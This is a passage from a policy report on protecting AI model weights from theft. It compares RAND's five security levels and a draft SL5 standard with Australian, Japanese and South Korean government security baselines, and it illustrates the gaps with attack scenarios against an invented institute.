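The scores are informed judgements, not measured success rates. RAND showed the experts draft scores, asked for corrections and held workshops where they could debate. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and some gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, so RAND chose scores near the centre of opinion. It rejected claims that a method was infeasible for a class of attackers that had already used it.

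The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers. They disagreed much more about physical intrusion, suppliers, human spies and what states can do. They disagreed most about whether attackers can draw on a large stock of zero-day flaws, and about how well attackers can learn secrets from a machine's power use, timing or emissions. Most experts agreed that nobody could estimate the danger of AI-specific attacks well.

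RAND thinks the scores for states may be too low. Many of the national security experts it consulted said most of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public, so public evidence understates what the best attackers can do.

### The five Security Levels

Each of the five levels should stop the attacker class with the same number, so SL3 should stop OC3. To place a defence, RAND took the attack method it blocks, found the lowest attacker class that scored above 1 for that method, and put the defence in the matching level. It then adjusted the lists with the experts. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

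| Level | Where the weights are | Independent layers of defence | US government standards, among others |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Mostly with an ordinary cloud provider | No set number | First stage of the US cybersecurity agency's zero-trust model |
| SL2 | Only on servers | No set number | NIST's framework for secure software development |
| SL3 | In a few central locations, on dedicated machines | Two | NIST SP 800-171 and CMMC Level 3, both for defence contractors |
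| SL4 | On physically separate machines with few connections | Four | FedRAMP High, for cloud services used by government |
| SL5 | On a completely isolated network, or in sealed devices that cannot output them | Eight | Protection equivalent to that for Top Secret intelligence |

A layer counts as independent only if it should still hold after every other layer has failed. RAND asks for more layers at the higher levels because it expects states to know of many zero-day flaws, each of which might defeat one layer.

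**SL1** is ordinary good practice, much of it also found in government baselines. Staff log in with a second proof of identity, which may be a code sent by text message, and have only the access their role needs. The company encrypts the weights, logs access to them and normally installs updates within two weeks. RAND considers this enough against only the most trivial attackers.

**SL2** requires a company to apply good security practice thoroughly and follow some rules specific to weights. Nobody may keep the weights on a laptop. The company must search its network for stray copies or prevent people from making them, and employees must use a hardware security key for anything that could expose the weights. Outside specialists must try to break in, and a qualified team must be on call at all hours. These measures should stop most professional hackers who are looking for an easy target. They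 are not meant to stop an employee with legitimate access, which is one of the biggest remaining risks at this level.

**SL3** guards against that employee, mainly by stopping even authorised people from reading the weights directly. RAND describes three ways researchers could still work with a model. They can use a program that accepts a question and returns only the model's answer, and similarly limited programs for further training. They can run their own code on a server that releases very little data. Or they can work freely on an isolated computer in a room that no storage device may enter or leave.

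The designer of such a program has to consider repeated use, because a researcher who can look up one weight at a time can copy the whole model by running the program billions of times. RAND suggests allowing at most 100 people to run their own code with limited output, 50 to use the isolated room and 20 to make copies. The company checks the background of all employees and rescreens people with access to the weights every six months. At least two people must approve changes to sensitive code. The security team needs at least two dozen people or 5 per cent of all staff, whichever is larger.

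**SL4** rests on the assumption that a state will eventually find a way past any software, so critical protections have to be built into hardware. The machines holding the weights communicate with the outside only through simple, specialised devices that cannot run an attacker's program, and a physical limit controls how fast data can leave. On those machines, the company uses confidential computing, in which a protected part of a chip decrypts and processes data without exposing it to the rest of the machine. The company also bans phones nearby, and even two employees together need further approval to enter.

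RAND also recommends checking staff more closely, through a programme like the one the US military uses to check the reliability of personnel who work with nuclear weapons. The company vets its investors too, because a state could use an investment to demand access. Its security team grows to about 100 people, including at least ten with direct experience of capable state attackers. RAND suspects that standard cloud services cannot meet the isolation requirements.

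**SL5** is for weights that a leading state would make it a top priority to steal. The company keeps them under armed guard on a network with no outside connection, and nobody may work on the system alone. Staff inspect equipment for hidden devices about once a week. Senior staff and people with sensitive access get personal protection, since a state might threaten them or their families. To serve customers, the company would need a sealed device that can run and adjust the model but never release its weights. RAND knew of no such device in 2024.

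The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and differed over details of SL3. They disagreed much more about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some also said the weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

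This disagreement matters because the lists of measures are only RAND's best estimates, based on interviews and past attacks. RAND did not test them by building a system to each level and having people attack it. It says the lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance scheme.

A company can test its own SL3 system by hiring skilled people to imitate a criminal group, but it cannot test an SL5 system this way, because imitating an OC5 operation would require 1,000 people with secret techniques working for several years. RAND's definition reflects this uncertainty by describing an SL5 system as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations.

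### What an output limit buys

Model weights are large, which helps the defender. If data can leave only slowly, an intruder who has beaten every other defence still needs a long time to copy them. The copying time is the file size divided by the connection speed.

Transferring one terabyte (8 trillion bits) out takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit (1 billion bits) a second, or about 93 days at 1 megabit (1 million bits) a second. RAND suggests limiting transfers to much lower rates, expressed as the share of the weights that may leave in a year. Its example for SL4 is 5 per cent, which for a one-terabyte model is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 12,700 bits a second.

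However, a thief may not need the whole file. Many models store each weight in 16 bits but work fairly well with four, which cuts the file to a quarter of its size. Some models also consist of separate specialised parts, and a quarter of such a model might be dangerous by itself. RAND therefore advises defenders to assume the useful part is at most a tenth of the full size.

| Output limit | Time for one terabyte | Time if a tenth is enough |
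|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 9 days |
| 5 per cent of the weights a year | 20 years | 2 years |
| 1 per cent of the weights a year | 100 years | 10 years |

The 1 per cent figure is RAND's example limit for SL3. It is stricter than the example limit for SL4, but it applies only to the servers where researchers run their own code, while the SL4 limit applies to every connection.

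Past intrusions lasted long enough that the limit needs to be low. The intruder at AIST had about 106 days, enough to take a full terabyte at 1 megabit a second. Intruders had access to South Korea's Onnara system for almost three years. Under a limit of 5 per cent a year, they could have taken about 140 gigabytes of a one-terabyte model in that time, more than the tenth that might be enough to be useful. The owner of such a model would be safer setting the limit at 5 per cent of that tenth, or 5 gigabytes a year.

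An output limit works even if nobody notices the intruder, which is a major advantage over most other controls. It also works against methods the defender has never heard of, as long as the stolen data has to pass through the limited connection. At SL4 the hardware sets the limit, for example through a slow cable, so an intruder with an administrator's password cannot raise it.

But it protects only that connection. It doesn't stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building or stealing a second copy from an ordinary server. A thief who already has an encrypted copy needs only the key, which may be just 32 bytes long and which they could send out in a fraction of a second. An attacker may also train an imitation on the model's answers, which requires far less data than copying the weights. An intruder who can run the model where it is may not need to take it.

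The limit can also restrict legitimate use. A language model produces text in short pieces called tokens, one at each step. If a token takes up about four bytes, a limit of 12,700 bits a second allows about 400 tokens a second. That would serve ten people at 40 tokens a second each, which may suit a small research group but not a public chatbot. RAND's experts disagreed strongly about output limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

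A monthly data allowance for each researcher is safe only if the company can stop an attacker from taking over many accounts at once. RAND suggests that each approved researcher could take out 1 gigabyte a month, with perhaps 50 accounts in all. At that rate, an attacker would need more than 80 years to copy a terabyte with one account, but only 20 months with all 50. Using all 50, the attacker could copy a tenth of a terabyte, enough to be useful, in two months.

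### The draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, is trying to give AI companies the option of SL5, the highest level, by 2028 or 2029. It wants them to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. A company that waited until a state was about to attack could not add these in time.

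The draft relies heavily on American rules for government secrets. It supplements NIST SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security controls, and later versions will build on the Defense Department's requirements for cloud systems that hold secret information. For buildings, it uses parts of ICD 705, the US intelligence agencies' standard for rooms that hold their most sensitive material. These rooms have continuous walls, floors and ceilings, are shielded to stop radio signals from escaping, and have no windows unless safety rules require them. People enter through two interlocking doors, and wireless devices are not allowed inside.

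Inside these rooms, the company runs a network with no connection to the outside world. The weights are in smaller "weight enclaves" within that network, each in a single building. A physical limit restricts how much data can leave an enclave. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet set a figure for this limit, but they suggest ways to work within one. For example, the company could remove a model's intermediate reasoning inside the enclave and let out only the final answer.

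This design is more concrete than RAND's description of SL5, but parts of it depend on technology that does not exist yet. The chips that run AI models would have to protect the weights even if an intruder controlled the rest of the computer or tampered with the chips themselves. Thiergart and colleagues report that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the computer's main processor for some of this protection, and that commercial chip makers do not claim their chips can withstand physical attacks. Adding these protections takes years, so AI companies have to persuade chip makers to start well in advance.

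Vetting may be even harder, because a private company can check references and monitor employees but cannot investigate them as a government can. The draft has five grades of staff vetting, and only people with the highest grade may enter the secure rooms without an escort. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether any private vetting scheme is good enough. They also ask whether a company's own security chief can credibly certify its buildings, which the government does for its own secret facilities. Self-certification would bring back the optimism bias that ANAO found in Australian agencies, with much more at stake.

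Incoming data is another gap, because an attacker could hide material in training data that corrupts a model or makes it leak information later. According to the draft, companies should hold outside data in a separate area and screen it, although today's methods cannot reliably catch a sophisticated attacker.

RAND also expected that SL5 would probably require help from national security agencies. The target of 2028 or 2029 therefore seems to depend on chip makers and governments as well as AI companies. Security leaders from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, which should make it more practical, although their companies would also have to pay to meet its requirements.

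### The cost to research

The higher levels slow down the people who develop and study models. Many researchers use software that gives them full access to the weights, for instance to find errors or examine how a model reaches its answers. RAND says much of this software would break the SL3 rules, so it would need rewriting or the work would have to move to an isolated room. At SL4, popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail a strict security review because they depend on so many outside components.

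SL4 also requires a wait of at least 24 hours before anyone can change the code that controls access to the weights. The delay gives colleagues time to spot a malicious change made with stolen accounts. But if an engineer needs five attempts to fix an error in that code, the repair takes at least five days.

The draft SL5 standard slows research by banning anyone from writing and running code interactively inside a weight enclave. A researcher who wants to know why a model gives a strange answer must write a test on the isolated network, wait for others to check and digitally sign it, and then run it in the enclave. A short result comes out through the slow connection. She must repeat the process for each new question, while on an ordinary system she might try twenty ideas in an afternoon.

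Companies that train one model across several sites would have an even bigger problem, because the sites have to exchange large amounts of data throughout training and the standard forbids direct network connections between enclaves. Anything above the output limit would have to travel on encrypted disks, perhaps once a day. Thiergart and colleagues say this may make such training impossible or force companies to find very different methods.

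Good design can avoid some of this burden. RAND argues that well-made interfaces let many people use a model while very few can reach its weights. A company can also keep its less capable models, and work that never touches the protected weights, outside the strictest zone. Even so, RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures that would most hinder productivity and collaboration, both on how much those measures would help and on how much they would hurt.

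### Ideas are harder to protect than weights

A competitor may want to know how a company trained its model as much as it wants the model itself. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to these training methods and design ideas, which are valuable because they reduce the computing power needed for a given result. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power that language models needed to reach a fixed standard.

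An output limit offers almost no protection here. Even the SL4 example of 12,700 bits a second would let a page of text out in about two seconds. A researcher can also explain an idea over dinner, show it on a screen at a conference or remember it after changing jobs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 attack methods, and the experts they consulted rated human spying highly feasible for every class of attacker.

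Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, dividing knowledge so that few people hold all of it. They define five insight security levels, each matched to one of RAND's attacker classes. An organisation first protects the weights to a suitable level, partly because stolen weights can reveal how they were made, and then adds measures for the ideas. It can choose a lower level for the ideas than for the weights, for example if it thinks a state is more likely to target the weights.

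The first two levels need little beyond good company practice, and the third adds formal classification of information and a programme against insider threats. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say the top two could restrict where researchers travel, who they talk to and whether they can work from home. They expect these levels to disrupt daily work more than the equivalent protection for weights, because a company can lock weights in one room but its researchers have to share ideas to make progress.

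## How close does a government baseline come to protecting weights?

An institute that fully complied with any of the three national baselines would still leave its model weights open to theft by a capable state. Australia's Essential Eight comes close to RAND's recommendations on logins and urgent patches, but it has no rules on where an institute keeps valuable data, who may copy it or how fast it can be transferred out. The Japanese and South Korean baselines cover more subjects, usually in less detail.

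ASD defines its maturity levels without reference to RAND's classes of attacker, and RAND refers mainly to American standards in its lists of measures. Matching the two therefore takes some interpretation, and the matches below are unofficial.

### The attackers that each level assumes

| Essential Eight | ASD's attacker | Closest RAND class |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Uses "commodity tradecraft" on any victim with a common weakness | OC1, and the least targeted attacks in OC2 |
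| Level 2 | Is more selective, but "somewhat conservative" with time, money and effort | OC2 |
| Level 3 | Adapts to the target and invests "some effort" in getting round its defences | Between OC2 and OC3 |
| None | – | OC4 and OC5 |

RAND's and ASD's levels match most closely at Level 2. RAND expects an SL2 system to stop most professional attackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target, and ASD's Level 2 describes much the same kind of attacker.

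SL3 assumes a stronger attacker than Maturity Level 3 does, although the two share a number. ASD's Level 3 attacker quickly uses exploits once they become public. RAND tells defenders at SL3 to assume that an attacker may already have zero-day flaws, or may have spent longer studying the system than its developers did. OC3 also includes insiders, such as a senior member of the research team, while ASD describes someone who starts outside the network and has to gain a foothold.

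No maturity level corresponds to OC4, the standard operations of leading intelligence agencies. An OC4 operation has up to a thousand times the budget of an OC2 attacker. According to the definitions that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce, it can also use state resources such as legal cover and the interception of communications. Australia's compulsory level is aimed at OC2 attackers, two classes below OC4.

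ASD grades attackers by how they behave and RAND grades them by the resources behind each operation, but the same group can appear at several levels on both scales. For example, RAND counts a capable hacking group as OC2 when it carries out a low-priority attack.

Japan and South Korea do not grade attackers in this way. Japan requires more protection for important systems than for ordinary ones, and South Korea's new framework grades information by sensitivity. For these two countries, only the measures can be compared with RAND's.

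### Comparing the measures

The table compares the baselines with RAND's SL3. Each RAND level includes the ones below it, so a baseline that falls short of SL3 also falls short of SL4 and SL5, the levels meant to stop attacks by states.

| What SL3 requires | Essential Eight, Level 2 | Essential Eight, Level 3 | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Weight storage:** few copies, on dedicated machines | Absent: no rule on where data is kept | Absent: same gap | Partly covered: institutes classify data and control its storage | Partly covered: separate work network |
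| **Interfaces:** nobody reads the weights directly | Absent | Absent | Absent: rules concern who may open a file | Partly covered: files leave through a controlled system, but staff can still read them |
| **Monitoring:** continuous checks on use of the weights | Partly covered: log analysis for internet-facing servers | Partly covered: adds internal servers and workstations | Partly covered: real-time log analysis on important systems | Partly covered: round-the-clock network monitoring |
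| **Physical security:** locked or guarded data centres, regular sweeps | Absent | Absent | Partly covered: controlled areas | Unclear |
| **Personnel:** training and an insider threat programme | Absent | Absent | Partly covered: training and separation of roles | Partly covered: quotas for security staff; vetting unclear |
| **Supply chain:** suppliers as secure as the institute | Partly covered: approved software only, but no checks on suppliers | Partly covered: adds approved drivers | Covered for contractors; partly covered for equipment | Partly covered: checks on network and security products |
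| **Software updates:** very frequent | Partly covered: up to a month for internal servers | Partly covered: 48 hours if urgent, otherwise up to a month | Partly covered: no fixed deadline | Partly covered: reviews focus on new equipment |
| **Credentials:** strong logins, minimum privileges | Partly covered: strong logins, but loose limits on privileges | Covered: adds strict and temporary privileges | Partly covered: institutes choose the login method | Partly covered: strong logins for remote staff and administrators |
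| **Testing:** skilled people try to break in | Absent: scans find only known flaws | Absent: same gap | Partly covered: short penetration tests | Partly covered: inspections and tests by the NIS |

The South Korean ratings for buildings and staff are tentative, because published accounts of the NIS guidelines concentrate on networks, budgets and equipment.

Moving from Level 2 to Level 3 of the Essential Eight improves monitoring, updates and credentials, which Level 2 already covers in part, but it fills none of the five rows that the Essential Eight leaves empty. An institute could therefore spend heavily on reaching Level 3 to protect its weights and still have no rule against keeping a copy on a researcher's laptop.

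An institute could reach Level 3 and still fall short of SL1, RAND's lowest level. At SL1, RAND expects an organisation to encrypt the weights and record which account accessed them and when. The Essential Eight requires neither. Agencies must log logins, administrators' actions and blocked programs, but not ordinary users opening files. Federal bodies bound by the PSPF must also follow its rules on staff and buildings, so they should be better protected overall than the two Australian columns suggest.

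The backup strategy may even make weights harder to protect. It requires agencies to keep copies of data to recover from an attack, whereas RAND wants as few copies of the weights as possible. A backup on a less secure server gives a thief an easier target. None of the eight strategies deals with misconfigured shared storage either. RAND cites the case of Microsoft AI researchers who accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data this way.

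In other respects the Essential Eight is stricter than RAND's lower levels. RAND's SL2 allows 21 days to install security updates on production systems, while Australian agencies have 48 hours to fix urgent flaws in online services. For routine fixes to internal servers, however, even Level 3 allows a month. RAND does not require strict lists of approved software until SL4, but Australia requires them on workstations from Level 1. ASD wanted to stop malicious programs from running on ordinary office networks, and these measures are among the most useful for doing so.

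Japan's common standards cover most of the rows that the Essential Eight leaves empty. The 2018 edition, by the Cybersecurity Strategic Headquarters, has sections on encryption, controlled areas, the transport and deletion of information, and staff who use their own devices for work, all of which matter to a body that holds weights. But each institute writes its own detailed rules, so two institutes could both comply even if one encrypts its model and locks the server room while the other treats its model as routine data.

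South Korea's network separation is the only measure in the three baselines that resembles the isolation RAND recommends at SL4. Under Korean separation, a scientist's computer, a payroll clerk's computer and the model may all be on the same work network. At SL4, the machines that hold the weights are also cut off from the institute's other computers, and simple hardware devices control every connection. Korean separation therefore keeps outsiders away from the weights but does much less to stop staff, or an intruder who has taken over a staff member's computer.

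None of the baselines stops an authorised person from reading a whole file. That makes sense for documents, because an official who cannot read a report cannot work on it. But most people who use a model need its answers, not its weights, so an institute can withhold the weights without stopping most of the work. A rule written for every kind of government data could hardly assume that people can do their work without reading the file.

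### Office computers and computing clusters

The Essential Eight suits office computers better than the machines that usually hold model weights. An institute would normally run a large model on a cluster, a group of linked servers that many researchers share. Most clusters run Linux, and people don't use them to read email or open invoices.

At Level 2, the strategies on macros and application hardening contain 21 requirements, not counting the logging and reporting rules they share with other strategies. Nineteen of the 21 concern browsers, Microsoft Office or PDF readers. They help protect a researcher's laptop, which an intruder might use to reach the cluster, but have almost no effect on the cluster itself. Some of Level 3's protections have the same limitation, because Credential Guard and three related features, which make it harder to steal an administrator's credentials or tamper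 with the system's core, exist only in Windows.

NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security* (2024) divides a cluster into four zones: user login, administration, computing and data storage. Level 2 protects each zone less than the one before it.

- **Access:** If users can reach the login servers from the internet, the institute must patch urgent flaws within 48 hours, allow only approved programs and analyse the logs. Users need a phishing-resistant login.
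- **Management:** Administrators need separate accounts and must connect through a jump server. But if that server does not face the internet, the institute has a month to patch it and need not analyse its logs.
- **Computing:** The institute also has a month to patch these servers. It need not restrict which programs run on them, and it has no deadline for updating the drivers of the graphics processors that run AI models.
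- **Storage:** The institute must protect backups from alteration and deletion, but it need not encrypt the original files or ask users to log in again before opening them.

The weights are the most valuable files, but they are in the last two zones, where the rules are weakest. ASD had good reason to concentrate on the edge of the network, since most attackers start there.

Level 3 would reduce the difference by extending application control and log analysis to internal servers. But application control conflicts with the purpose of a cluster, because researchers change their programs all day and would need approval each time. Thiergart and colleagues accept this requirement for code that runs near the weights, but would let most other research continue in a less restricted part of the isolated network. A national supercomputing centre with hundreds of outside users would struggle to impose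 the requirement on everyone.

Patching is also harder on a cluster. Installing a new operating system version usually means restarting the servers, which interrupts any calculation in progress, so a team three weeks into a training run will want to wait. Software made for AI adds risks that an office network does not have. RAND cites a 2024 report by the security company Oligo on an attack campaign aimed at AI workloads. Under the Essential Eight, such software would normally fall among "other applications", which have a patching deadline of one month at both Level 2 and Level 3.

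At SL3, RAND recommends keeping model weights on machines that are not used for less secure work or shared with other organisations. Public research clusters are meant to be shared, so an institute would have to set aside part of its cluster for the model or buy separate machines, and no baseline would require it to do so.

### Three attacks on a compliant institute

Suppose an invented Australian body, the Saltbush Institute, meets every requirement of Level 2 with no exceptions. A company has lent it an unpublished one-terabyte model for testing. The Institute keeps the model on its shared cluster, where 40 researchers can open the files and four administrators can open everything. The cluster's internet connection carries 10 gigabits a second.

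**A stolen administrator session.** An intruder enters the network through a zero-day flaw in the VPN device, as may have happened at JAXA in 2024. Patching can't prevent this because no patch exists. The intruder then needs administrator rights. A fake login page would fail because Saltbush's administrators use security keys, and a malicious email would not reach their administrator accounts. So far, the baseline has worked well and slowed the intruder.

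The intruder looks for another route and finds a flaw in the jump server. The vendor released a patch ten days ago, and an exploit is already public. Saltbush plans to install the patch next week, well within the month it has for an internal server. The intruder breaks into the jump server, waits for an administrator to log in and takes over the open session. The security key doesn't prevent this because it protects only the login, which the administrator has already completed.

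At full speed, copying the model takes about 13 minutes. A careful intruder might instead send out 20 gigabytes a day, which would take 50 days for the whole model, or five days for the tenth that RAND assumes could be enough. On a cluster that already sends large datasets to other universities, the extra traffic might not stand out. Saltbush's central logs record the administrator's activity and are protected from tampering, so investigators could later work out some of what happened. But Level 2 doesn't require anyone to analyse the jump server's logs in the meantime.

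Level 3 would have made this attack considerably harder. Saltbush would have had to patch the jump server within 48 hours and analyse its logs, and could have blocked the intruder's program. Its administrators would also have had to work from specially secured computers. In a real case that RAND cites to show why this matters, the breach of LastPass, a password manager company, began on an employee's personal computer, through a flaw in media software that the vendor had patched more than two years earlier.

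One of the 40 researchers accepts a bribe to hand over the model. She logs in with her own security key, opens files she has permission to open, and copies them to a portable drive over several evenings. None of the eight strategies stops her, because she doesn't need administrator rights, malicious software or an unpatched flaw. The original files remain in place, so nobody notices a loss.

Saltbush's vetting under other parts of the PSPF might have identified her as a risk before she got access, although it can't detect a bribe offered later. In Japan, she would probably have broken the institute's rules on classified information. Those rules would help the institute discipline her but might not stop her. On a separated South Korean network, she could not upload the files directly, so she would have to carry them out or use the transfer system, where a colleague might see what she had sent.

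RAND's SL2 is not designed to stop her either, so this weakness is not unique to government rules. At SL3, she could question the model through a restricted program but could not copy the file. The number of people with access also matters, and the baseline does not limit how many may have ordinary access. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a state has a 1 per cent chance each year of recruiting any given person, independently of the others. With 44 people, the chance that it recruits at least one within three years is 1 − 0.99¹³², or about 73 per cent. With ten people, it is about 26 per cent.

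**A compromised supplier.** Saltbush's researchers use a free software library that volunteers maintain. An attacker takes over a volunteer's account and hides malicious code in the next version. Saltbush installs it promptly, which is normally good practice. When a researcher runs a job on the cluster, the malicious code runs with that researcher's permission to read the model.

RAND cites two similar cases. In December 2022 attackers compromised a component used by PyTorch, a popular machine-learning toolkit. In March 2024 an engineer reported a backdoor in xz, a compression tool, that could compromise the software administrators use to log in to Linux servers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts considered software supply chain attacks feasible even for the least capable class of attacker, so the attacker need not be a state.

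Patching helps the attacker here because it delivers the malicious version. Fast patching is still worthwhile, since known flaws are a much more common danger, but it cannot protect an institute from its own suppliers. Application control would not help much either. Level 2 does not require it on the computing servers, and even at Level 3 Saltbush would probably approve a genuine release of a library it already trusted.

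Japan's supplier rules are the strongest of the three, but they work through contracts, and an institute has no contract with the volunteers behind a free library. South Korea checks network devices and security products before use, but those checks would not cover the library. South Korea's network separation would be more useful, because if the cluster had no connection to the internet, the malicious code could read the model but could not easily send it anywhere.

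All three thefts succeed partly because Level 2 contains no limit on how much data can leave the cluster. RAND's example of a limit at SL3 is less than 1 per cent of the weights a year. Under that limit, the intruder in the first case could have taken less than 10 gigabytes in a year instead of a terabyte in 13 minutes, unless the stolen administrator rights allowed the intruder to raise the limit. The same limit would have applied to the malicious library but not to the researcher with a portable drive, so Saltbush would also have needed to control what people carried out of the building.

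### A floor is not a ceiling

This comparison arguably holds the baselines to too high a standard. ASD calls the Essential Eight a minimum and refers organisations that face determined attackers to its longer catalogues of measures.

The comparison would be unfair as a criticism of ASD, but it is useful to anyone deciding where to put a model. A minister who hears that an institute is "fully compliant" may assume that its model is safe, and a company may ask for a compliance certificate before lending its weights. Both need to know that the certificate covers defences against a different kind of attacker from one who would try to steal model weights.

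An institute aiming for the stronger security levels would still have to meet ordinary baselines, because those levels build on them. At SL3, RAND asks organisations to implement NIST SP 800-171, a general standard for protecting sensitive government information held outside government, or an equivalent. RAND's higher levels add stricter government standards, and Thiergart and colleagues say SL5 also needs most of the controls in existing high-security baselines.

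The Essential Eight alone would be a poor candidate for the "equivalent" in RAND's phrase, because NIST SP 800-171 also covers areas such as staff, buildings and the handling of storage media. Japan's rules come closer because the eight protections that Japanese institutes must demand from contractors derive from the same NIST standard. A Japanese contractor may therefore face requirements closer to this part of SL3 than an Australian agency does under the Essential Eight.

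Baselines may also help against states indirectly. RAND notes that an attacker who uses a valuable zero-day flaw risks exposing it, which would let the vendor fix it and prevent its use in other operations. An attacker who can get in by guessing a password doesn't have to take that risk. If an institute has closed the easy routes, even an intelligence agency has to consider whether the model is worth risking a zero-day. It may well take that risk for a model it badly wants, and a large agency may have several such flaws to spare. For a less valuable model, the baseline could be enough to make the agency choose another target.

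Experience with critical infrastructure suggests that this effect has limits. In its 2023 threat assessment, which RAND cites, the US intelligence community judged that several foreign agencies could penetrate and disrupt American infrastructure. RAND concludes that the requirements and resources in those sectors do not consistently keep foreign states out. ASD generally suggests Level 3 for critical infrastructure, so an institute that holds weights would be unwise to treat even that level as enough. But American operators follow different rules, and some may not have complied with them, so the assessment does not show what full compliance would have achieved.

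### When most bodies miss the floor

About one in five Australian federal bodies reports reaching Level 2, so Saltbush is better protected than most real ones. Bodies below that level are vulnerable to individuals as well as states. A single professional with $10,000 and a few weeks might be able to break in and sell what they found.

Australian bodies score lowest on multi-factor authentication and restricting administrator privileges, the Essential Eight controls that would most directly protect a Linux cluster holding weights and that come closest to RAND's recommendations. They score highest on macro controls, which have almost no bearing on such a cluster. An institute with average results would therefore be weakest on the controls that could best protect its model's weights.

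Brass-Gershovich and colleagues provide some support for putting these basics first. The experts they consulted thought that even the least capable attackers could exploit exposed passwords and badly configured systems, mainly because defenders make mistakes. Their research concerned the theft of AI research ideas, but a stolen password can give access to weights just as easily. RAND's own experts disagreed about much else but overwhelmingly agreed that well-implemented security foundations are important. RAND generally advises organisations to make one level work properly before spending on the next, although those in a hurry may have to start on slow items, such as buildings, at the same time.

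An institute could reasonably leave its office network as it is and first secure a few isolated machines that hold the weights, before fixing every old laptop or issuing security keys to all staff. Keeping those machines in a sealed room with no network connection would protect the model from most intruders on the office network, even if that network failed half of the Essential Eight. For a small institute with one valuable model, this may be a much better use of money than raising every department to Level 3.

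But the isolated machines would still need patches, administrators and people to check who had used them. If the institute neglects these tasks in its offices, it may neglect them on the isolated machines too. In a separate study of how governments enforce security standards in sectors such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, RAND identified four elements that compliance depends on: leadership and institutional capacity, security requirements, verification, and enforcement. A stricter rule for weights supplies only the requirements. Some South Korean research institutes have had one security specialist or none, while RAND suggests a team of at least two dozen for SL3. At that level, two people must approve each change to sensitive code. An institute with one specialist would have to give the second approval to someone who may not understand the change.

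## What would a public institute have to add to its baseline?

An institute that publishes its model's weights doesn't need to keep them secret, so it may have little to add to its baseline. The best-known national models in South Korea and Japan have published weights. An institute that holds a powerful unpublished model would have to add a great deal, and even its country's rules for state secrets would leave gaps.

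### Which national models need secrecy?

In 2025 South Korea's science ministry launched a competition to develop home-grown AI models. By August 2026 three teams remained, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage, according to Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*. Two of these companies have published models that anyone can copy without breaking into a system. LG released K-EXAONE 2.0, which has 750 billion parameters (roughly, weights), under a licence that allows commercial use, as Herald Business' *LG AI Research unveils K-EXAONE 2.0 with 750 billion parameters* reports. SK Telecom released its 519-billion-parameter A.X K1 under the same licence, according to Computer Weekly's *South Korea debuts foundation model in sovereign AI push*.

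In November 2026, LG instead offered its next version, K-EXAONE 2.5, through a free API, which lets outsiders send questions to a model running on someone else's computers (이, 2026, *LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다...한국형 소버린 AI도 성장중*). LG said users had found large models hard to run on their own equipment. An API does not give out the weights, so they stay secret unless LG also publishes them.

Two other state-backed projects could produce weights worth stealing. In September 2026 the ministry chose a consortium led by Naver Cloud to build two cybersecurity models, one mainly for defence and one for attack, as The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud consortium to develop sovereign AI model for cybersecurity* (2026) reports. The attack model will look for flaws and work out how to exploit them, and the defence model will learn to detect and block the attacks, according to 장 (2026), in *[인터뷰] 2000억 투입한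 네이버, '보파모'로 사업보국 실현…"AI 보안 주권 지킬 것*. The consortium's public members include KISTI, which hosts the science ministry's monitoring centre.

The consortium plans an open-source release, but Segye Ilbo's *네이버클라우드, ‘한국형 보안 AI모델’ 개발* does not specify whether the release will include the attack model. The consortium also wants the models to work on closed networks, which would normally mean installing copies at the sites that use them. If the attack model is left out of the release, every public body with a copy will have to protect it, because a thief could target whichever body has the weakest security.

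The second project is much larger. The government plans to invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.48 billion) in developing a frontier model from 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (2026). The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told parliament in October that the model would have between 2 trillion and about 10 trillion parameters, according to 이 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 프런티어 AI 경위 따지자…배경훈 "대통령 지시사항이 아니다*. Universities and researchers may take leading roles, according to The Standard's *South Korea plans to develop US$3.5 billion frontier AI model*, so a public institute could hold the weights.

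The ministry does not appear to have announced whether it will publish the weights, and its aims conflict on whether it should. Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung called the model a national security and strategic asset, but set the goal of coming close to the best Chinese open models, according to 안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진" [일문일답]*. A state that can download a Chinese model of similar quality has less reason to steal a Korean one. Secrecy would matter more if the Korean model turned out better than expected, or if its developers trained it on data that nobody else has.

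Japan's public research models have mostly been open. RIKEN helped train Fugaku-LLM, a 13-billion-parameter model, on its Fugaku supercomputer, and the developers published the weights in 2024. The National Institute of Informatics, an inter-university institute outside the common standards, leads the LLM-jp project, which has published both weights and training data. The Australian government does not appear to have a comparable programme. An Australian institute is more likely to adapt an open model or borrow a company's unpublished model than to train its own, and it would need to keep the weights secret only if it borrowed an unpublished model.

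An institute that publishes its weights still has to stop anyone from replacing the public files with a tampered version. It may also hold confidential training data. The Naver consortium has collected about 830 terabytes of raw security data, and 22 of its members have offered to contribute. Because models can memorise parts of their training data, publishing weights trained on such data could reveal some of it.

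### Rules for state secrets

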